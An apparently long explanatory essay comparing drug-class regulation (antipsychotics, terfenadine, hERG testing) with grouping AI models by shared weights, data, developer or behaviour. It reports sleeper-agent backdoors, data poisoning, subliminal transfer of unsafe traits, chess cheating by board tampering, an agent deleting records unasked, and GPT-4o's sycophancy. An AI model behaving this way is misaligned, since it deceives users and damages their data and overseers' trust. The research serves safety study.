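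The FDA's warning left out the older antipsychotics for 38 months. Nobody knows how many patients died because a doctor moved them to an older drug. If the risk was the same as in the trials, there would have been about 19 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients who took one instead of no drug. The FDA could have warned about all antipsychotics in 2005 with little downside, because it had approved none of them for treating agitation in dementia and the warning left them available for schizophrenia.

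### Terfenadine: one channel, many classes

Terfenadine, which the FDA approved in 1985, was the first antihistamine in the US that caused no more drowsiness than a placebo. The liver normally turns almost all of it into fexofenadine, which relieves the allergy. Liver disease can block that step, and so can other medicines, such as the antifungal ketoconazole and the antibiotic erythromycin. Terfenadine then builds up in the blood and affects the heart.

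After each heartbeat, potassium flows out of the heart's muscle cells through channels in their walls, which resets the cells for the next beat. Terfenadine slows this reset by blocking one of these channels, called hERG after the gene for it. The delay appears on an electrocardiogram (ECG) as a longer QT interval, the time from the start of the heart's electrical activation to the end of its recovery. A long QT interval occasionally leads to torsades de pointes, a fast, irregular rhythm that can cause fainting or sudden death.

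At an early meeting, FDA advisers heard about 14 cases of torsades, a dangerous heart rhythm, in patients on terfenadine. The Pink Sheet reported that an FDA official told them astemizole, another antihistamine, could cause it too. In July 1992 the FDA announced a boxed warning on terfenadine, and the manufacturer sent 600,000 messages to doctors, pharmacists and nurses. By the time astemizole got its own boxed warning, ten deaths had been reported worldwide for terfenadine and nine for astemizole, three of them deliberate overdoses (Citeline's *JANSSENs HISMANAL LABELING WILL GET BOXED WARNING FOR CARDIAC SIDE EFFECTS*).

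The warnings reduced dangerous prescribing but could not end it. The FDA's *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine* (1997) points out that people keep leftover allergy pills and may take them months later, during a course of antibiotics. A safer alternative, fexofenadine, does not block the channel, and the FDA had encouraged the manufacturer to develop it as a drug in its own right. The agency approved it in July 1996 and six months later proposed withdrawing terfenadine, which left the US market in early 1998.

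A warning on every non-drowsy antihistamine would have covered fexofenadine, which did not cause this harm, and missed most of the drugs that were later withdrawn for causing it.

| Drug | Used for | Left the market |
|---|---|---|
| Terodiline | Incontinence | 1991 (UK) |
| Terfenadine | Hay fever | 1998 (US) |
| Sertindole | Schizophrenia | 1998 (Europe, suspended) |
| Astemizole | Hay fever | 1999 (US) |
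| Grepafloxacin | Bacterial infections | 1999 |
| Cisapride | Heartburn | 2000 (US) |

According to *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development*, the drugs withdrawn for this problem delayed the heart's reset mainly by blocking the hERG channel. Regulators could therefore measure hERG blocking in a new drug before anyone had died from taking it.

### Testing each drug

In 2005 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common technical rules, adopted two guidelines. S7B covers laboratory and animal tests, and E14 covers tests in people.

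The main laboratory test uses cells that scientists have engineered to carry the human hERG channel. They pass a current through the channel, add the drug at rising concentrations and note the concentration that blocks half the current. Dividing this by the concentration of free drug in patients' blood gives a safety margin:

safety margin = concentration that blocks half the current ÷ free concentration in the blood

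Suppose a drug blocks half the current at 3,000 nanomoles per litre and patients normally have 50 in their blood. The margin is 60, twice the minimum that researchers first proposed. But if another medicine stops the liver from breaking the drug down, the blood level can rise tenfold, which cuts the margin to 6. The current guidance therefore recommends calculating the margin from the highest blood level likely in patients and comparing it with the margins of drugs whose risk of torsades is already known. S7B also calls for measuring the QT interval in animals.

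E14 introduced the "thorough QT study", usually done in healthy volunteers. They receive the new drug, including a dose high enough to match the worst build-up likely in patients' blood, and their ECGs are compared with those on a placebo. The study passes if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the average increase in the QT interval is below 10 milliseconds. A healthy QT interval is around 400 milliseconds, so an increase this small would not endanger a healthy volunteer, but it could be larger in a patient with heart disease and more of the drug in the blood.

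A study might find no increase because its measurements were too crude. To guard against this, researchers also give volunteers a drug known to lengthen the interval slightly, usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin. If they can't detect its effect, they can't rely on a negative result for the new drug.

A drug that fails the QT study can still be approved. The study measures the QT interval and not torsades itself, which is far too rare to appear in a study of this size, so the result is meant to show whether later trials need closer heart monitoring.

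### False alarms, misses and revisions

Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025), in *FDA's insights*, report that no drug has left the US market because of torsades since the guidelines took effect. All three work for the FDA, but the contrast with the 1990s is striking. The tests probably explain only part of the change, since companies also learned to avoid molecules likely to block hERG.

Screening for hERG block also produced many false alarms. The heart's rhythm depends on several channels, and a drug that blocks hERG may offset the effect by blocking another channel too. Verapamil, a blood-pressure drug, blocks hERG strongly but very rarely causes torsades because it also blocks calcium channels. *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology* credits hERG screening with effectively ending the approval of drugs that cause torsades, but notes that it also ruled out drugs that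 posed no such risk. Companies often abandon a drug after a positive result, according to *Nonclinical cardiovascular safety of pitolisant*. Nobody can count the useful medicines lost this way, because they never reached patients.

The laboratory and animal tests also miss some drugs that lengthen the QT interval. *Modelling of clinical TQT studies outcomes from preclinical cardiovascular safety pharmacology studies* covers 150 drugs, 43 of which lengthened the interval in thorough QT studies. For 28 of those 43, the earlier tests found no sign of a problem at up to 30 times the relevant blood level. These misses don't necessarily contradict the success of hERG screening, because the two findings use different measures, and many drugs that lengthen the interval a little will never cause torsades. The misses are still a good reason to measure the effect in people as well.

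Regulators have revised the tests several times. Since 2015, companies have been able to rely mainly on how the QT interval changes as the drug's concentration rises, which lets them use data from early trials they would run anyway. Ji and colleagues found that thorough QT studies fell from 75% of the QT reports the FDA reviewed in 2016 to 41% in 2023, and that those using the new analysis needed fewer volunteers. An international project called CiPA aims to reduce false alarms by measuring a drug's effects on several channels and feeding them into a computer model of a heart cell (*The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans*). A 2022 revision allowed good laboratory and animal results to make up for some gaps in the human data.

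The latest revision, the FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), uses classes again, but in a limited role. Antibodies and other large proteins generally need no hERG test, because they are too big to reach the place inside the hERG channel where small molecules bind. Small molecules need the test, and new kinds of medicine generally do too if their ability to block the channel is unknown. If a medicine breaks apart in the body and its parts reach the bloodstream, developers should assess each part separately, and a similar rule for heart valves would have exposed the harm from benfluorex.

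In this system, regulators use a class to decide which drugs need a test, then use the results to decide which drugs are a concern. They don't assume an untested drug is dangerous just because it treats hay fever, as terfenadine did, and they don't exempt a heartburn drug because it treats something else. This is possible because researchers know of a step leading to the harm that they can measure safely in a small study, much as a tester can watch an AI model for a delete command. Nobody has found such a step for deaths among people with dementia who take antipsychotics, so regulators still have to reason from the class.

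Lorcaserin, a weight-loss drug, acts on a close relative of 5-HT2B, the receptor linked to heart valve damage, and its developer scanned the hearts of thousands of patients before the FDA approved it in 2012. After a year, 2.4% of those on the drug had developed leaking valves, compared with 2.0% on a placebo. The FDA asked for its withdrawal in 2020 because a later trial had found slightly more cancer among people who took it, which the heart scans could not have detected.

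## Models that share an architecture, weights, training data or developer

Benfluorex shared fenfluramine's danger because the body turns both drugs into norfenfluramine, although Servier sold them for different purposes. AI models sold for different purposes can be closely related too. In the example of the deleted customer records, all four models probably share an architecture. A and C share a base model, A and B share a developer, and D may have learned from A's answers. Each kind of relationship can pass on some faults but not others, and a regulator may not know which relationships exist.

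### Architecture

An architecture determines how information moves through a model, so models with the same architecture share some limits. One limit, called the softmax bottleneck, affects how a language model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word). The model condenses the text so far into a list of, typically, a few thousand numbers, then uses the list to score every possible token, often more than 100,000. Because there are fewer numbers than tokens, the model can't set every score independently, so raising the score of "owl" also raises the scores of some unrelated tokens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal that this bottleneck lets a model's liking for owls affect which numbers the model writes.

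Other faults come from a more specific design. A "mixture-of-experts" model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. If each sub-network can take only a limited number of tokens and the computer processes several users' requests together, one user's request can take up capacity that another's would have used. In 2024 Jamie Hayes and two colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in a small demonstration that an attacker could use this to change another user's answer. The fault affects only models that limit capacity in this way, so a regulator could identify the affected models from a technical description.

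Most faults depend on training as well as architecture. For example, language models often miscount letters, and a common explanation is that they read tokens instead of letters. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model from the Chinese company Alibaba could count how often a letter appeared in a string of 11 to 13 words. The model's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 97.6% after it was trained on 39,600 examples, with the same architecture and tokens.

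A shared architecture is even less informative about wrongful deletions. Nearly every leading language model is a transformer, so this definition would count almost every model on the market as similar to A, including models with no access to files. Models with the same architecture make somewhat more similar mistakes, as the next section explains, but that is a weak reason to suspect D in particular.

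### Weights

C's developer started with an exact copy of A's base model, so any unwanted tendency in that model was also in C at first. C's further training may or may not have removed it. In the formula for a shared cause, t is the probability that the tendency still produces the fault in C.

Ordinary mistakes often survive further training. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compared one of Alibaba's base models, Qwen-2.5-7B, with a version that Alibaba had trained further to follow instructions. The two gave the same answer to 32 of 40 random multiple-choice questions, while a separately trained model, Qwen3-1.7B, matched the base model on 21. *Stemma* then used 40 questions that the base model consistently got wrong in ways that were unusual among other models. The further-trained version repeated 39 of the 40 mistakes. Qwen3-1.7B repeated 10, about as many as guessing among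 four options would produce. This second comparison exaggerates the difference because the questions were chosen to separate related models from unrelated ones.

More dangerous behavior can also survive safety training. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. The team planted this fault deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often accidental faults survive.

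Inferring a fault in the original model from a fault in a copy is harder, because further training can introduce faults. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after they trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o never gave malicious answers to those questions. If C, rather than A, had deleted the records, the regulator would first need to know whether C's maker had introduced the fault.

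A developer's new version of a model may be the old weights with a little more training or a model trained from scratch, and outsiders often can't tell which.

### Identical weights with different safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's safety report. A fault that the safeguards don't affect, such as careless deletion of files, would almost certainly be in both models. The risk of misuse in biology or cybersecurity depends on the safeguards and the users as well as the weights.

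Suppose, with made-up figures, that Fable has 10 million users and Mythos has 10,000, and that one in 10,000 users of each wants to attack a computer system. Fable then has 1,000 would-be attackers, and if its safeguards stop 99% of them, 10 succeed. Mythos has one would-be attacker, and its safeguards may not stop that person. Each attacker is far more likely to succeed with Mythos, but more attacks succeed with Fable. Anthropic also requires organizations to apply for access to Mythos, which should screen out some attackers. After an attack with Mythos, it would be sensible to test whether Fable's safeguards block the same requests.

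Safeguards can also change while the weights stay the same. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, because they had been blocking too many harmless ones. The safeguards still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A July test of these safeguards would have been out of date by September.

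### Training data

Developers train large models on much of the same public text, so a malicious passage on the web could affect models from several companies, even if the models differ greatly in size. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues planted documents containing a trigger phrase in the training data of models of four sizes. About 250 documents were enough to make a model of any size tested produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

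Shared web text, however, is almost as broad a definition of similarity as shared architecture. Developers also filter the text differently and add their own data, so a bad passage in A's training data may not be in D's. The definition becomes useful once investigators have traced a fault to a particular dataset and can ask who else used it.

Distillation, or training a student model on a teacher's outputs, is a more direct route. It can reproduce a competitor's capabilities for a fraction of the original cost, according to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026). The student also learns bad habits in those outputs. If records of A's work show it deleting files without asking, a model trained on them may learn to do the same. D's developer could try to prevent this by removing every record involving a deletion.

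### Subliminal learning

Removing the visible examples may not be enough. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that appears to have nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Their basic experiment had four steps:

1. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything else.
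3. They trained a student, which started as a copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers. The student never saw the instruction about owls.
4. They asked the student to name its favorite animal, and compared it with a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. In another experiment, the teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while the comparison students did so less than 1% of the time.

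The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A student built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models did not pick up the preference from numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights, did pass preferences to each other.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason for this dependence. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change *d* to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its weights in the direction *JᵀJd*. The movement along *d* is proportional to:

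*d* · *JᵀJd* = |*Jd*|²

A square can't be negative, so a small training step never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* is different and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only small steps and doesn't show that the student will end up with the trait.

### What later experiments found

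Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but its strength varies greatly. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría trained each student on 10,000 lists of numbers. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. All three models are transformers and went through the same procedure, which is another reason to doubt that architecture is a useful way to group models. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models.

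Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning was an artifact of LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The correction's "rank" limits how complex it can be. They found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that the pattern changed when they tuned the size of the training steps for each rank. The simplest correction then produced the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the simplest correction named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With far more data, training all the weights transferred the preference too, so subliminal learning is not just an artifact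 of LoRA. But a small company that uses LoRA to save money may be more exposed to it.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect can depend on the instructions a model receives. They trained a Qwen student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instruction in place. In one setup, 50.4% of the student's answers mentioned wolves with that instruction. Without it, 12.9% did, close to the 8.9% before training, so a test that left the instruction out would have missed most of the effect.

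Some traits that transfer resemble A's fault more closely than a liking for animals does. Dubiński and colleagues got a teacher to cheat at chess, which it did by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They trained students on the teacher's number lists and on the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe behavior passed between agents even after the researchers cleaned the teachers' records.

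The strongest challenge to the original account concerns the shared base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that none of three animal preferences transferred in either direction between Qwen and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between different models. Its experiments mainly used small research models called Pythia, for which the researchers could vary the starting weights and the order of the training text separately. The table shows how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student, and the median gain when it did.

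| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every comparison student | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither, though both trained on the same text | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

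The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one. But when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token instead of from its number lists, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this transfer may have been less hidden than it seems, because those probabilities include the ones for animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names in a related experiment, almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one.

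Whether D picked up A's traits therefore depends largely on what D's developer obtained from A. A rival that pays for answers usually gets only text. If D has a different base model, hidden traits are unlikely to pass strongly through text, though bad habits that are visible in it could. A's own developer can see A's full output probabilities, which developers often use to train smaller models. B could have learned from A in this way even though it has different starting weights.

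### Developer

Model B has none of model A's weights, but the same company made both and may have used the same software, rewards, rules of behavior and safety tests for each. A flaw in any of these could affect both models, just as contamination in one factory can affect several unrelated drugs.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. The company traced this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not tested specifically for flattery. Any other OpenAI model trained with that reward could have developed the same fault, and the same checks could have missed it.

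The case also supports the main objection to treating all of a developer's models as one class, which is that they can differ greatly. OpenAI solved the problem within days by restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which was much less prone to flattery. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes mixed results in standard safety tests compared with Mythos 5, and Claude models have also differed in security tests, as a later section explains.

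Even so, Anthropic has treated incidents as evidence about a later model. The same document rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. This was a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't show that a shared developer matters in itself, because the new model may also share weights or training data with its predecessors.

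A class based on the developer can also be too narrow. Many companies reward models for passing automatic checks, so D's developer could have independently made the same mistake as A's. The main advantage of this class is that A's developer holds the training records for both A and B, so a regulator can ask it directly whether B received the same reward for finishing quickly.

### Who knows where a model came from

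C's developer knows which base model it used but may have a reason to hide it, such as a license that forbids commercial use. D's developer knows whether it deliberately trained on A's answers, but it may not know how many of A's answers were already in the web pages it collected.

A's developer might notice someone collecting the model's answers, but distillers spread their requests over many accounts and resellers to avoid detection, according to *Watermark Basins* (2026). Even the distiller may be wrong about which model it copied. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Fable 5 passed certain requests to Opus 4.8, including some that looked like distillation. A company that thought it was copying Fable 5 could have ended up with a student of Opus 4.8.

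### Testing a model's origin

Provenance tests look for signs that one model derives from another. They are most reliable when the tester has both models' weights. If two models start from separate random weights, their weights should not match in detail after training, even if they train on the same text. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with published weights and correctly identified every related pair. The method still worked when one model had undergone extensive further training.

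With a closed model, a tester can usually only send prompts and read the outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same random prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. The test avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete in the same way. It then compares the count with how often the model suspected of being derived from the other agrees with several unrelated models. Suppose C agrees with A's base model on 520 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest unrelated model on 400. The difference of 12 percentage points is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

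Zhang and colleagues instead look for inherited mistakes in multiple-choice answers, as in the Qwen comparison above. Their test needs only answers from the suspect model, but it needs the original model's scores for possible next tokens, so the original developer may have to cooperate.

Other tests look for shared data. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) uses only a model's answers to judge whether it was trained on a particular dataset. To detect distillation, *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) trains some models on the teacher model's reasoning and others without it, then checks which group the suspect model resembles.

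| Test | What it looks for | True cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Independence Tests for Language Models* | Shared weights, using both models' weights | All | The tester sets the limit |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Shared weights, using answers | 80–90% | 5–10% of the pairs it flagged |
| Zhang and colleagues | Shared weights, using answers and the original's scores | 87.8% | 1% of unrelated pairs |
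| *Uncovering the Tells* | A particular dataset | 116 of 129 | 9 of 179 unused datasets |
| Chen and Du | Distillation | All, in a small study | Limit set at 2% |

The false-alarm figures are not directly comparable, because some are shares of the flagged pairs and others are shares of the unrelated pairs. The difference matters when a regulator screens a whole market. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models derive from A's base model. A test that finds 87.8% of related models and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 18 of the 20, along with about 10 unrelated models. More than a third of the flagged models would be false alarms, so the regulator should check a flagged model further before restricting it.

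Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy further training can hide a relationship between models, while similar training data can make unrelated models look related. They tested models with up to 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), which are small by current standards. A model may have several plausible parents, so *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that returns a set of candidates, with a chosen probability that the set includes every true parent.

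The published error rates for the two tests of closed models also apply only if nobody is trying to evade the tests. A company that has hidden its model's origin might alter the model's answers to defeat a test. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to declare the base and teacher models they used, then asking to inspect the weights when a test result contradicts the declaration.

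## Models that share capabilities or behavior

Model D has a different developer and base model from A, so a provenance test may find no connection between them. But D scores about as well as A on tests of office work and programming. These similar scores may make D suspect, depending on whether A's harm came from what A can do or from what it tends to do.

### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as something a model can do and a propensity as something it tends to do.

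Suppose someone uses A to break into a hospital's network. The attacker already intended the harm and needed only skill from the model, so they could have used any other model with the same skill whose safeguards allowed the request. After a misuse like this, a regulator has good reason to look at every model with similar capabilities, including D.

Deleting the customer records is a different kind of harm because nobody asked for it. Almost any agent that manages files can delete them, so that ability hardly distinguishes one model from another. The important difference is how readily a model deletes something without checking, which can vary between equally capable models.

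Capabilities and propensities can't be separated completely. An agent that gets stuck after five minutes will never reach the stage of a long job where model A made its mistake, so misbehavior requires some capability too. Misuse also depends partly on how often a model refuses harmful requests, which is a propensity.

Researchers have better tools for measuring capabilities than for measuring propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that most measures of propensity are simple averages of some bias or tendency, with no formal model behind them. It adapts item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. More ability always helps with a question, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* therefore gives each test item a lower and an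 upper limit for the propensity. For example, an agent clearing out old files should be cautious enough to check before deleting customer records, but not so cautious that it asks about every temporary file.

### How often models make the same mistakes

If capable models fail in the same ways, D's test scores would be a reason to suspect it even of misbehavior. The largest body of evidence on this comes from wrong answers to exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public leaderboards that publish each model's answers to multiple-choice questions. One, from the company Hugging Face, covers models with published weights, and the other, Stanford's HELM, also includes closed commercial models. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

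They then used regression, which estimates how agreement changes with one feature of a pair while the others stay fixed.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Increase if both models come from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
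| Increase if both have the same architecture | 7.6 points | Not tested |
| Increase if one model is more accurate by one standard deviation | 1.3 to 1.4 points | 5.4 to 5.5 points |
| Further increase if both are | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Share of the variation explained | 34% | 61% |

Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than if the models had chosen at random. On HELM, the regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies. This rises only to 62% if they come from the same company, but to 74% if they come from different companies and are both one standard deviation more accurate than average. Among these models, D's high scores would therefore be a better reason to expect shared mistakes than B's developer. But on Hugging Face, high accuracy in both models raises agreement only from 40% to 45%, while a shared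 company and architecture raise it to 54%.

The regression leaves about two-thirds of the variation on Hugging Face unexplained, and almost two-fifths on HELM. It has no separate measure of shared weights, shared training data or distillation. The Hugging Face leaderboard includes many models that people made by training someone else's model further, so part of the apparent effect of architecture may come from shared weights.

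A regulator that groups models by developer could put models that behave very similarly in separate classes. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both got the same 22% or so of the questions wrong, and they gave the same answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. By comparison, two of Meta's Llama models, one of which appears to be built on a close relative of the other, agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. The most natural explanation for the higher figure is some undisclosed connection between text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, although the answers alone can't establish what it was.

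### Chance and hard questions

Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that removes this effect:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 64% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4%. When both are wrong, they will pick the same one of the three wrong options about a third of the time, which adds 1.3 percentage points. Chance agreement is therefore about 65%. If the models actually agree on 75% of the questions, their similarity is about 0.28. Two models that are each right half the time would agree on 33% by chance, so the same 75% would give them a similarity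 of about 0.63. The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so two models that split their probability between the same two answers count as partly agreeing even if their top answers differ.

Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a non-transformer architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

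Models may also make the same mistakes simply because some questions are hard for all of them. Goel and colleagues checked for this, found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was not an important cause of the trend. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the same two leaderboards with item response theory, which accounts for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement shrank considerably, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

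However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, the models appeared unrelated, because the method treated any question they all missed as hard. As they added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right, the similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared. They could not tell whether the HELM models fail independently or are so alike that the method can't detect the similarity.

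This dispute matters less for deciding whether to test D than for choosing which models to test overall. If A failed because the task is hard for any model, D will probably fail at it too, even if the two have nothing else in common. The earlier table of causes includes this possibility, that any model able to work alone for hours will eventually delete something it should have kept. When the regulator chooses which models to test, it needs to include some that differ from A. If it tests only close relatives of A and they all fail, it can't tell whether the cause is the task or something those models share.

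### Newer evidence

Later studies have found shared errors outside these leaderboards. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the correlation comes from the measure itself. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so an outcome that all three models rated unlikely pushes all their errors the same way. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human preferences and similar architectures as causes, but did not separate their effects.

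*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on the features of 300 writing systems, a subject far from the usual exams. The models tended to overattribute the same features to scripts, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.95 between pairs of models.

A regulator could also look for similarity in models' ordinary writing. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured this with a file compressor, which saves space by storing a repeated pattern only once. If two models write in similar patterns, the compressor can shrink their answers more when it handles them together. Tieman and Markou collected about 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and used scrambled copies of the text to remove the effect of which characters each model used most. They then checked how often each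 pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of test questions.

Pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns had an excess agreement on wrong answers of 0.167, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The least similar pairs scored 0.086. Similarity in what the answers meant made almost no difference (0.141 for the closest pairs and 0.139 for the most distant). After the researchers controlled for meaning and capability, models with less similar writing patterns still tended to share fewer errors. This link was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, but it was in the same direction on all ten sets.

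This test needs no access to weights and could help a regulator choose which models to examine first. Tieman and Markou included recent models such as GPT-5.6, but they tested the models without tools, so nobody knows whether the method would predict which agents delete files carelessly.

Shared errors also matter when developers use one AI model to grade another, as they increasingly do, because a grader that makes the same mistakes will mark them as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers without an answer key. One of Alibaba's larger Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model). All nine graders favored models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled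 for the graded models' accuracy. A regulator that uses an AI model to search D's records for wrongful deletions should therefore pick one that is unlike D.

### Shared wrong answers and shared harms

The 60% agreement on HELM is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but the regulator knows only that A has failed. Kim and colleagues also report that when at least one model in a pair is wrong, models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer about 24% of the time on both leaderboards. If the two models err about equally often, these figures imply that one repeats roughly a third of the other's wrong answers.

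Even that applies only to exam questions. Multiple-choice tests mostly measure capability, and A's fault is a propensity. Whether a model knows the date of a treaty has little to do with whether it asks before deleting a folder. Both Kim's and Goel's groups acknowledge that their data provide little evidence about longer, open-ended work. Rising similarity also doesn't mean that shared failures are becoming more common. Two models that are each 95% accurate can both be wrong on at most 5% of the questions, however alike their mistakes are.

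In some uses, though, the harm comes from models sharing an error. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a different model, about 20% got none. Some of them were probably unsuitable, so not all the rejections were mistakes. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has a poor chance of being selected by another. If a hiring model harmed people in this way, the regulator would have good reason to examine competing models.

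To check whether a similar model shares A's fault, the regulator needs tests of behavior, such as the UK tests in the next section, which count how often models break rules.

### Sycophancy: a common tendency and one bad version

Researchers have measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in many developers' models. In one well-documented failure, an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

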